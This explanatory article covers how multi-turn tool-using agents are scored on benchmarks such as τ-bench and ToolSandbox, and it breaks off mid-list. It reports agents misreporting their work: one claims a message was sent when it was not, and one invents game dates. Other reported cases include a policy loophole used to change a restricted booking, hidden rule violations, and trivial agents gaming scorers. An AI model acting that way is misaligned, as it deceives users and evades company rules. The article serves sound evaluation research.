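# Metrics for multi-step conversational agents: success rate, final-state similarity, missed milestones and pass^k

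## How a conversational agent is tested

A conversational agent is a program that talks with a person over several turns and acts for that person by calling tools. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce language. A tool is a software function, such as one that cancels a flight reservation. The model writes the function's name and arguments, and other software runs it and returns the result to the model as text. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents*, contrast such agents with chatbots, which mostly produce replies, and with tool-using agents that handle a single request and often lose track of longer exchanges. A conversational agent has to find out what the person wants, often by asking, and then change the right records.

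Those records make testing practical, because a researcher can check them after the conversation to see whether the agent rebooked the flight. Researchers still have to decide how to score the agent, since it may complete three steps out of four, or rebook a flight correctly in one attempt and fail at the identical request in the next. They have used the share of tasks an agent solves, how closely the final records match the correct ones, the share of required steps it misses, and how often it succeeds on every repeat of a task.

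### Two benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and the software that runs and scores them. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, launched τ-bench (tau-bench, for "tool-agent-user") in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline, in which the agent must follow the company's written rules. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom help desk where the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. In March 2026 Sierra released a third version, *𝜏³-Bench*, which has live voice calls and a banking domain with 698 company documents to search, and corrects errors in the older tasks.

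Apple's *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone assistant. It has 1,032 test scenarios built around 34 tools for functions such as contacts, messages, reminders and settings. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to conversations with images and has 511 tools and 258 scenarios.

Both families are still in use. The experiments in *Prefix Executability* (October 2026) cover 200 ToolSandbox scenarios and all 164 tasks in the base airline and retail sets of τ³-bench.

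### The parts of a test

Each task uses a set of databases. The τ-bench shop has 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders; the ToolSandbox phone has a contact list, a message store, reminders and settings. The world state is everything in those databases at a given moment. The agent can access the databases only through tools, some of which read data (look up an order) and some of which write it (cancel an order). In τ-bench, the same tool call on the same world state always gives the same result. This is mostly true of ToolSandbox too, but a few of its tools, such as weather search, rely on outside web services whose answers can change.

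A second language model plays the customer. This simulated user follows hidden instructions that give it an identity, a goal and some preferences. In one τ-bench task, it plays a concise customer who wants to move her latest reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same day, and who would accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible. The agent knows none of this until the customer brings it up. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. Lu and colleagues found that a simulated user given only a goal tended to make up details when asked for them, so they also wrote down what the user does and does not know, and added sample dialogues. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

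The policy is the set of written rules the agent must follow. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but permits a cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The customer above has a basic economy ticket less than a day old, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. The tools also enforce some rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. They don't enforce the baggage rules, so the agent can enter the wrong number of paid bags without getting an error. ToolSandbox has no comparable set of rules, only a short prompt instructing the agent not to guess at arguments and to ask when a request is ambiguous.

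The answer key, which the agent never sees, records what should have happened. In τ-bench, it consists of the correct changes to the databases plus any facts the customer needs to hear. In one task, a shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The key contains one change, the return of the bottle, and two figures, 54.04 and 41.64. This kind of key works only if the instructions leave a single correct outcome. If they didn't specify a payment method, the simulated user might pick a different card in each attempt, and the final databases would differ even if the agent made no mistake. ToolSandbox's answer keys are lists of events, as the example below shows.

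### From the first message to the last

A trial is one complete attempt at one task. The test software loads the databases in their starting state, and the simulated user makes a request. The agent then replies or calls a tool. After receiving the tool's output, it can call another tool or reply to the user. A ToolSandbox trial with GPT-4o as the agent takes about 14 turns on average, counting every message between user, agent and tools, and includes about four tool calls.

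The simulated user normally decides when to stop. In τ-bench it writes a special stop marker, and in ToolSandbox it calls an end-of-conversation tool, the only tool it has. Limits keep unproductive conversations from continuing indefinitely. Yao and colleagues allow the agent 30 actions in τ-bench, counting messages and tool calls. In ToolSandbox, Lu and colleagues cap the number of turns and instruct the simulated user to give up after five failed tries. A trial's trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool outputs and changes of state. Scoring is based on the trajectory and the databases, not on whether the simulated user seemed satisfied.

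### Why two trials of one task differ

The same task usually produces a different conversation each time it is run, even though the databases, instructions and policy stay the same. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, choosing each one at random according to the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated user's to 1, so the user words the same request differently in each trial and the agent has different text to respond to. They want this variation because real customers also describe the same problem in many ways.

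Setting both temperatures to zero does not make the trials identical. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and a different batch size can alter the output. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and colleagues ran each task four times at temperature 0, and agents still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 trajectories from agents that repair software. Even at temperature 0, the success rate from a single run per task had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Those agents had no customer to talk to, so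 testing a conversational agent adds a second model and another source of variation.

Much of this variation is harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 19 tasks to six models, ten times each, at temperature 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 across repeats and the arguments scored 0.69, while fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, and many were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Differences in tool order did predict failure, with models right 90% of the time where the order was stable and 61% where it was not. The task set is small and a wrong argument can ruin a booking, so the result is better evidence that harmless variation is common than that arguments can be ignored.

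### Many trajectories can be correct

Lu and colleagues point out that an agent can finish a task with different tools, with the same tools in another order, or by trial and error. A scorer that compared each trajectory step by step with one reference transcript would therefore mark down a lot of good work. Lu and colleagues instead list only the events that matter, and fix their order only where order matters. Yao and colleagues check the final databases and the information the customer received.

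Lu and colleagues describe τ-bench as a benchmark in which the agent's actions must match "a single predetermined sequence". This looks like a misreading. τ-bench's answer keys do list the correct write actions, but Yao and colleagues hold the outcome fixed and state that the dialogue can vary and that the agent may make various read calls.

### One task and five trials

A ToolSandbox task shows how much can vary. The user wants to send a text message, and the phone's cellular service is off, which the user does not mention. While service is off, the send tool returns a connection error. The agent has to work out that it should switch service on, and then send the message. (In harder versions low battery mode is on as well, and blocks the cellular switch until the agent turns it off.)

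Lu and colleagues define four milestones for the task. A milestone is an event that must happen during a trial, such as a particular tool call or change of state:

1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent calls the contact search with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the send tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

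ToolSandbox also defines minefields, which are events that must not happen. In one task, the agent cannot find out the current time, so it would have to invent one to call the tool that computes time differences. Calling that tool sets the trial's score to zero. The texting task used here has no minefield.

As an invented example, suppose a user wants to tell a friend named Dana "Running late, home by seven", and one agent attempts the task five times.

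| Trial | What the agent does | World state at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | Turns service on, looks up Dana, sends the message | Service on, expected message stored |
| B | Looks up Dana, tries to send, gets the connection error, turns service on, sends again | Same as A |
| C | Turns service on, looks up Dana, tells the user the message has gone, but never calls the send tool | Service on, no new message |
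| D | Turns service on, looks up Dana, sends "Running late, back by seven" | Service on, message stored with the right number and altered text |
| E | Does everything in A, then deletes an unrelated contact | Service on, expected message stored, one contact missing |

A and B are good work by ordinary standards. B's failed attempt appears in its trajectory but has no effect on the databases. C is worse than it looks from the dialogue alone, which reads like a success because the simulated user cannot see tool calls, believes the agent and ends the conversation. D is arguable, because Dana learns what she needed to know, but in words the user did not choose. In E, the user gets exactly the message they asked for but may not discover the missing contact for weeks.

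Four metrics summarize trials like these. Task success rate is the share of trials that count as solved, with each trial scored 1 or 0. Final-state similarity measures how closely the final records match the answer key. Its strict form, final-state comparison, accepts only identical databases, while ToolSandbox's similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and also gives credit for milestones along the way. The missed-milestone ratio is the share of a task's required milestones that the agent fails to reach, averaged over tasks. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks, so it depends on the agent's record across all of A to E.

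## Task success rate

The task success rate is the average of the 1-or-0 verdicts on an agent's trials:

success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Here N is the number of trials and sᵢ is the verdict on trial i. If every task has the same number of trials, averaging within each task and then across tasks gives the same result.

Suppose the scorer passes each of the five texting trials only if its final world state is identical to the answer key. A and B pass. C fails because there is no new message, D because the wording differs, and E because a contact is missing. The success rate is 2/5, or 40%.

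Task success rate is easy to calculate, but the result depends mostly on what designers count as solved and how much work they include in one task.

### What counts as solved

A designer can run several checks on the same trial. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a support ticket, where the checks are whether the agent resolved it, whether the conversation took fewer than ten turns, and whether the tone was appropriate. The designer can require every check to pass, set a threshold for a weighted total, or mix the two. A trial in which the agent resolves the ticket in twelve turns might score 1 or 0, depending on which rule the designer chooses.

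One of the stricter definitions comes from the bank Capital One, where Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *T1-BENCH*, built 525 customer service tasks with 76 tools. Some tasks involve a single kind of service, such as hotels or bars, and others combine up to eleven. For each task, human annotators wrote a reference set of tool calls. A conversation passes only if all of these measures reach 100%:

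- Tool recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent also made. Repeated calls to one tool count separately.
- Parameter recall is the share of the reference arguments that the agent supplied. The scorer pairs each reference call with the agent's most similar call to the same tool.
- Output match is the share of reference calls whose exact output appears somewhere in the conversation.

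This rule doesn't penalize extra calls. In the texting example, the reference calls would switch service on, look up Dana and send the message. Trial E includes all three, so it would pass despite the deleted contact, and the success rate would be 60% instead of 40%. But the rule is stricter than a check of the final databases in another way, because the reference calls include searches and filters. An agent that finds and books the right hotel through a different search can fail.

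Winata and colleagues tested 12 models with three trials per task and found an average single-trial success rate of 29.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 made 95% of the reference calls, supplied 88% of the arguments and reproduced 79% of the outputs, yet it failed all three trials on about half of the tasks. A language model rated its conversations 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness. That rating is weak evidence that the agent did well, because such ratings correlated only moderately (0.53) with human annotators' ratings on 60 conversations.

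These agents probably do fail often, but the rule probably also rejects a lot of good work. Winata and colleagues attribute the failures to larger sets of tools and frequent switches between services, and the success rate does fall as tasks combine more services. But no model ever passed any of the ten longest tasks, which combine eight or eleven services. Anthropic advises that a rate of zero over many trials usually points to a broken task, not an incapable agent. These tasks may be sound and just very long. Still, one missing search is enough to fail them, so the zero rate is poor evidence of how much of the work the agents completed.

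A definition of success can also be too lenient. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and then added conditions for success. A run that τ-bench had scored as a success still counted only if the agent also followed the company's policy and described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the user's stated wishes and answered their questions. GPT-5 judged whether the agent met these conditions. On the online shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order. GPT-5's own rate fell from 79% to 58%.

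GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, which is a reason for caution about its own score, though less so about the order of the other two. The researchers also read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected, and agreed with it in about 94% of cases. They acknowledge that their stricter rule is weak in treating every violation as equally disqualifying, so a slightly misstated rule counts as much against the agent as a forbidden refund.

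### How large a task is

The same conversations can produce very different success rates depending on whether the scorer counts requests or whole conversations. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) reports both rates. Each of its 2,620 conversations has three requests, the first of which is deliberately vague. In one conversation, the simulated user asks when the big game is and specifies a Lakers basketball game in October only when the agent asks for details. The other two requests build on the agent's answers. The benchmark's tools are 11,004 functions from 1,827 web services, and their responses are stored or written by a model instead of coming from the live services. A language model judges each request separately and passes it only if the agent fully met the user's need.

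The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of the requests, but it resolved all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. If its successes were independent, it would have resolved all three in about 34% of conversations (0.696 × 0.696 × 0.696). The actual rate is higher, so successes cluster in the same conversations. Gholami and colleagues suggest that this happens because some problems are easier throughout, or because an agent that finds the right tool early tends to keep succeeding.

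| Agent | Requests resolved | All three resolved | Dialogue quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 36.4% | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5% | 33.9% | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 61.0% | 29.0% | 0.709 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 60.9% | 29.3% | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 25.1% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 0.817 |
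| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 24.9% | 0.693 |

Success rate also depends on the number of requests in a conversation. Every agent did best on the first request. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 74.7% of first requests, so a benchmark that stopped there would have given it an even higher success rate. The scoring may account for part of the later decline, because the judge sees only the tool outputs for the current request and sometimes marks a figure as invented when the agent had looked it up earlier.

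The gap between step and task success rates widens as tasks get longer. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each step right completes 77% of five-step tasks but only 36% of twenty-step tasks. On *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate healthcare administration software, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks and 51.9% of whole tasks.

In ToolTurns, the choice of unit changes the agents' scores far more than their ranking. The nine agents rank almost identically in the two success columns, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. ToolTurns is only one benchmark, and all its conversations have three requests, so the agreement might be weaker where task lengths vary.

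### Success and dialogue quality

The last column of the table shows a quality score. A language model rates each conversation on correctness (30% of the score), consistency with tool outputs, relevance and efficiency (20% each), and adaptability (10%). The ranking by quality has a correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking by requests resolved. GPT-5.4-mini ranks first on quality but second to last on success, while GLM-5.2 ranks seventh on quality and second on success.

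Gholami and colleagues attribute much of this to how little GPT-5.4-mini does. It made 3.6 tool calls per conversation, the fewest of any agent, and responded to 28% of opening requests without calling a tool. An agent that makes few calls and doesn't contradict their results scores well on efficiency and consistency, even if the user gets no answer. In 63 conversations, GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 for quality but resolved none of the three requests.

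In one example, a user wants details about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool returns a list of phone brands that is cut off at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini reported the problem and gave up each time, scoring 0.925 for quality and zero out of three for success. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the phone database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge, scoring 0.60 for quality and three out of three for success.

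Most users would prefer the second conversation, but the success judge accepted facts that no tool had confirmed. That might be fine for facts about a well-known phone but dangerous for an account balance. The low correlation is good evidence that judging a conversation by how pleasant and tidy it is is a poor substitute for checking whether the agent did the job, but weaker evidence that the success verdict is always the better judgment.

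### What the average hides

A task success rate of 40% could come from an agent that always solves two in five tasks and never solves the others, or from one that solves every task in 40% of trials. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, but comparing repeated trials of each task can. The success rate also leaves out most of what happened within each trial.

Success rate gives a near miss the same score as an attempt that made no progress. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task on which three models passed 91.7% of the automated tests in each of five attempts, yet none of those attempts counted as a success. The likely causes were small errors in output format or in handling unusual inputs. The 91.7% can also mislead, because fixing the last few errors may take a large share of the work. Among the texting trials, C turned service on and found Dana's number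 before failing, and it also scored 0.

The average also treats all failures as equally bad. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a harmless formatting error counts the same as deleting files. They had a language model look for rule violations in 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and grade the severity of each as low, medium or high. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe ones were rare. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

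Success rate also doesn't capture differences in honesty. When the ToolTurns user wanted the exact date and time of a Lakers game, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a date and admitted that it could not confirm the time. GPT-OSS-120B made up the dates of three home games and claimed they came from the league's website. Both agents scored 0. A company that selects agents by success rate alone therefore can't tell which ones admit what they don't know, even though a user can recover from an admitted gap much more easily than from an invented date. The same problem arises in the texting trials, where D changed one word, C left the user believing a message had been sent, and E destroyed a contact's details.

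### Errors before recovery

Trial B succeeded only after a failed attempt to send the message. One-shot success is a stricter measure that counts only trials the agent solved with no failed action. Of the five texting trials, only A qualifies, so the one-shot success rate is 20%.

*WISE-Flow* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. Its method uses a language model to turn logs of past service conversations into workflows, which are ordered steps with the conditions each step needs. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the most relevant workflows and gives them to the agent as guidance. The researchers ran ablations on ToolSandbox with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent, changing one part of the system in each experiment to find out what it contributes.

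One ablation compared having the model write workflows in a single pass with having it use three separate passes for analysing the logs, drafting a workflow and revising it. Another replaced the matched workflows with random ones from the same collection.

| Version of WISE-Flow | Success rate | One-shot success |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows written in one pass | 84.63% | 65.88% |
| Workflows written in three passes | 87.50% | 86.25% |
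| Matched workflows | 94.61% | 80.92% |
| Random workflows | 91.45% | 65.79% |

In both comparisons the success rate changes by about three percentage points, while one-shot success changes by 20 points in one and 15 in the other. When workflows were written in one pass, 18.75% of all trials succeeded only after an error, compared with 1.25% when they were written in three. So the extra passes mostly helped agents avoid mistakes on tasks they would have solved anyway, which barely affects the ordinary success rate.

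The small changes in success may be due to chance. For the agent with matched workflows, Zhou and colleagues report a standard deviation of 7.68 points in the success rate, more than twice the difference between matched and random workflows. Chance is a less likely explanation for the changes in one-shot success.

Success rate and one-shot success can also move in opposite directions. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agent plain-text workflows instead of raw logs, success rose from 88.88% to 93.00%, while one-shot success fell from 71.63% to 70.88%. The drop is too small to support much of a conclusion, but the agents solved more tasks without making fewer errors along the way.

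One-shot success counts a mistake only when a tool returns an error, so it misses cases where an agent successfully deletes the wrong contact and then restores it. It also penalizes some failed calls that are reasonable. In trial B, the user never mentioned that service was off, and the error message was a quick way to find out.

### The case for a yes-or-no verdict

Designers keep the average success rate, despite how much it leaves out, partly because customers usually need the whole job done. Winata and colleagues call end-to-end completion "the critical measure of effectiveness" for deployed agents, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. A traveller who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another is worse off if only the cancellation goes through, so it would be wrong to give that trial partial credit.

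This argument is strongest when the parts of a task depend on each other. In ToolTurns, a user who learns the date of a game but never gets an answer to a later question has still gained something. Counting that conversation as a complete failure understates what the agent did, and the success rate per request seems closer to the user's experience. The yes-or-no format doesn't determine whether to score whole conversations or single requests, so the designer has to choose the unit that suits the task.

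Another advantage of success rate is its simplicity. Rabanser and colleagues, who want much more than an average, still call mean success "a clean optimization target". People may also find it easier to agree on a verdict than on a quality rating. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. When Gholami and colleagues compared their language-model judge with human annotators, agreement beyond chance was 0.68 for success and 0.53 for dialogue quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. The formulas for the two figures differ slightly, so the gap is only suggestive.

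Because success rates are simple numbers, readers may also compare ones that measure different things. Claude Opus 4.8's 69.6% on ToolTurns is the share of requests that a language model judged successful, while the 29.3% average on T1-Bench is the share of conversations that reproduced every reference call. We can learn almost nothing about the agents from the difference between these figures. Comparing success rates is much safer within one benchmark, using the same definition and unit, though the reversal of Mistral and Kimi in Cao and colleagues' results suggests that even there the order may depend on the definition.

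The 40% success rate for the five texting trials is a fair measure, but only of how often the user got exactly the right result and no damage. A and B deserve equal credit on this measure because Dana received the same message both times. A developer choosing between two versions of the agent would also want to know about B's failed attempt. Here it caused a moment's delay, but if the failed call had been a card payment, the customer might have seen a declined charge.

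## Comparing the final database with the correct one

τ-bench has one of the simplest definitions of success. Only the final databases and the facts the customer received count, not how the agent got there.

### How τ-bench scores a trial

Yao and colleagues score each trial in four steps:

1. The scorer runs the write actions in the answer key on the starting databases. The result is the target database.
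2. It compares the target with the database at the end of the trial. The action score, r_action, is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise.
3. It searches the agent's messages to the customer for each required fact. The output score, r_output, is 1 if they all appear and 0 otherwise.
4. It multiplies the two: r = r_action × r_output.

Take the shopper with the water bottle, the pet bed and the office chair. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and returning the bottle ($54.04) saves her more than exchanging the furniture for cheaper versions ($41.64). The key's single write action is a call to the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card, and both amounts are required facts. Here are four ways an agent might finish the task:

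| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle, mentions both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle, mentions only 54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanges the furniture, mentions both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle but refunds a different card, mentions both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Many tasks have no required facts, and for those only the database matters.

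The message check is cruder than the database check because it is a plain text search. An agent that told the shopper she would save $154.04 would pass, because "154.04" contains "54.04". An agent that told her she would *not* save $54.04 would also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists the handling of negation among the checks that τ-bench fails.

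### Why ignore the path?

Yao and colleagues point out that people are often needed to judge trajectories because correct ones vary so much. Customers decide whether the agent solved the problem, and experts decide whether it followed the rules. This is slow, and the judges may disagree. A program can compare two databases quickly and produce the same result every time.

The comparison covers the whole database, so it detects changes nobody asked for, such as the deleted contact in trial E. It can also detect mistakes that the customer overlooks. In one τ-bench trial, a simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent picked the wrong lamp, and the customer approved it without checking its features. Yao and colleagues traced 36 failures in the shop to a GPT-4o agent. About 55% involved wrong arguments or wrong information like this,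 25% were wrong decisions under the shop's rules, and 19% were requests that the agent only partly completed.

The obvious alternative to comparing databases is to have a language model read the transcript, but this seems to be much worse at catching forbidden changes. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 trials on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks with two GPT-4.1 models as agents. Two people labelled 120 trials without seeing any automatic score. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the records or leave them alone. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with those labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 trials.

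| Scorer | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Language-model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Same judge, given the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Did a write occur when the key has one, and only then? | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answer "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

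In 11 of the labelled trials, the agent made a change it should not have, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. τ²-bench's scoring failed all 11, and so did the crude check in the fourth row, which needs only one fact per task and no model. The judge passed all 11, apparently because the conversations ended smoothly.

The judge in the table was GPT-4.1 mini, a weak model by 2026 standards. A stronger judge passed 6 of the 11 incorrect trials. When Im also gave that judge the policy, it correctly failed all 11 but also failed most of the correct trials. A better model therefore reduces the problem, but neither version of the stronger judge could replace the database comparison here.

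The comparison makes mistakes too, and it is more often too strict than too lenient. In 11.2% of trials it failed work that the human labellers accepted as correct, and in 7.0% it passed work that they rejected. Its agreement on policy is slightly worse than that of answering "yes" every time.

### One correct outcome per task

Most of the work of writing a task is making sure that only one final database is correct. Yao and colleagues drafted each set of instructions, tested it with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the trajectory for signs of ambiguity, tightened the wording and repeated the process. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. They describe this as accepting slow, careful annotation to make evaluation fast. They acknowledge a possible bias, since one model's behaviour shaped the wording of all the tasks.

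This method works better for records that the agent can't word in different ways. The return tool's arguments are all identifiers, so the agent has no choice in how to write them. A text message can be worded in several ways, and trial D fails because of a single word. A designer could prevent this by having the simulated user dictate the exact message, but then the task would no longer test whether the agent can write a sensible message from a loose request. Another option is to compare text approximately, as ToolSandbox does.

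The policy also has to lead to only one outcome for each task. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a τ²-bench airline task where this wasn't true. In the answer key, the agent refuses to change a basic economy booking because the policy forbids changes to those flights. But the policy does allow customers to move to a higher cabin, where flights can be changed. Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the customer first and then change the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure because the booking is unchanged in the answer key.

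Each step followed the written rules, the customer got the new flight, and the airline would collect the price of the upgrade. But an airline might consider this an evasion of a restriction it meant to enforce. The policy doesn't settle whether the agent was wrong, but under the answer key this counts as a failure, and anyone reading the score would assume that the agent had broken a rule or misunderstood the request.

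Other tasks have similar problems. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited two τ²-bench domains for policies that are silent, ambiguous or contradictory, and so permit several defensible outcomes. The affected tasks lowered different models' scores in different ways, and made every model less consistent across repeated trials. Cao also found that an agent can exploit a gap only if the policy is unclear and the tools are permissive. That fits the airline case, where the booking tools did not block the upgrade or the change that followed.

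More checks don't necessarily solve this problem. In their earlier work on τ-bench, Cao and colleagues found tasks where a check written in ordinary language accepted an alternative solution, but the database comparison rejected it because the comparison penalized any change at all. Designers can correct keys like these only if they foresee the alternatives or an agent finds them.

### What the final database leaves out

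Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient. Their example is an agent that issues a return without getting the explicit confirmation the policy requires from the customer. The final database is the same whether or not the customer agreed. In a real shop, that confirmation is the customer's last chance to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong item.

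The comparison also misses damage that the agent repairs. Suppose the agent in trial E deleted the contact and then created it again with identical details. The final database would match and the trial would pass. Passing the trial may be reasonable for a contact, but it is riskier for a flight. In the simulation, an agent that cancels a reservation by mistake can book the same seat again because no other customer is competing for it, whereas at a real airline the seat might be gone.

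Comparing final databases also misses wasted work, like the failed attempt in trial B. Cao and colleagues had a model rate how well each agent avoided redundant or irrelevant calls. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 0.76 out of 1 on the airline tasks, against 0.94 for GPT-5, because Kimi often repeated identical calls. But GPT-5 took 147 seconds per airline task, compared with 50 for Kimi and 26 for Mistral-Large-3. None of these differences affects the success rate, even though a company would pay for the extra calls and a customer would notice the wait.

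A correct final database can also be weak evidence that the agent used the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. The retail rules are close to common sense, so an agent can usually reach the right outcome without reading them. High retail scores therefore show that an agent can process returns and exchanges, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a company with unusual rules.

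### How often a correct database hides a violation

Several groups have measured this in 2026, and their figures range from about 1% to 78%. Most of the spread seems to come from differences in what they count as a violation.

The lowest figure comes from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which covers 1,368 retail trials and only two rules. An agent must verify the customer's identity before accessing product records, and it must not change an order's address after modifying its items. Agents broke the identity rule in 17 trials, 13 of which received full reward. They broke the address rule in 3 trials, all with full reward. At most 16 trials, or 1.2%, therefore had a violation that the database comparison missed. The comparison can't detect a broken address rule because changing the address before the items, which is allowed, produces the same database as the forbidden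 order.

The highest figures come from Cao and colleagues, whose stricter rule rejected between 27% and 78% of the τ-bench successes, depending on the model and the domain. Those rejections cover false statements and ignored preferences as well as forbidden actions. Their percentages for each type of violation in the airline tasks imply that GPT-5 took 13 forbidden actions in about 120 successful trials, Kimi 14 in about 96, and Mistral 23 in about 80. At most, then, about 11%, 15% and 29% of their successes included a forbidden action, if each action was in a different trial.

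For two of the three models, those rough estimates are close to a result from Im, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026). They found that 8–17% of the calls that changed records in τ²-bench's airline domain were hidden policy violations, even though the final state matched the key. Their figure counts calls and the estimates count trials, but roughly one in ten still seems a reasonable guess for how often a fairly good agent breaks an airline rule on the way to a correct database. The evidence for retail is more limited.

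A precise rate may not exist, because people disagree about what the policy requires. Im's two labellers agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of trials after a meeting to align their criteria. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.31, where 1 is perfect. So the low scores in the policy column of the earlier table partly reflect uncertain labels.

Stricter checks can also penalize harmless behaviour. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the trajectory against them. One airline trial earned full reward on τ²-bench but scored 85 out of 100 on AgentPex, because the agent did not look up the customer and reservation again after a cancellation. But the second lookup came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted. If the cancellation tool had already reported success, many developers would be happy to skip the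 extra calls.

### Agents that pass without doing the work

In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returns an empty response would pass these tasks. It scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, higher than GPT-4o's 35.2%, and 6% on the retail tasks.

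They also describe a spamming agent, which outputs everything in the database. It changes nothing either, so it passes the same tasks. It also passes tasks that leave the database unchanged but require the agent to state a fact, because the fact is somewhere in its output. In one such task, the required text is "4". The spamming agent scores 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. Repeated trials wouldn't reveal the problem, because both agents behave the same way every time.

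Zhu and colleagues turn these problems into a checklist for benchmark designers. For comparisons of final states, it has three items:

- The answer key should include every final state that a successful agent could reach.
- The comparison should cover records the task doesn't concern as well as those it does.
- The correct state should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it through trivial or random changes.

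They judge that τ-bench meets the first two items but fails the third because of the refusal tasks. Their judgment on the first item seems too lenient given the Claude Opus 4.5 case, although that case came later and involved τ²-bench.

Refusal tasks are still useful despite the do-nothing result, because they test an agent's ability to hold back, which real agents often lack, at least under the airline's rules. GPT-4o scored below 38%, so it must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing. In Im's trials without extra safeguards, agents changed records when they should have left them alone in 19.3% of airline trials and 0.8% of retail trials. However, the check gives the same score to an agent that read the policy and explained the refusal, one that crashed, and one that falsely told the customer a refund was on its way.

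One remedy is to require the agent to state a fact that only a working agent would find, such as the date that makes a ticket ineligible. Zhu and colleagues recommend another, which is to publish the scores of trivial agents next to the real ones. An airline score of 45% is much less impressive when an agent that says nothing scores 38%.

### How τ²-bench combines its checks

τ²-bench adds three checks to the original two. Barres and colleagues let the designer of each task choose from this list:

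- The database check compares the final database with the target, as in τ-bench.
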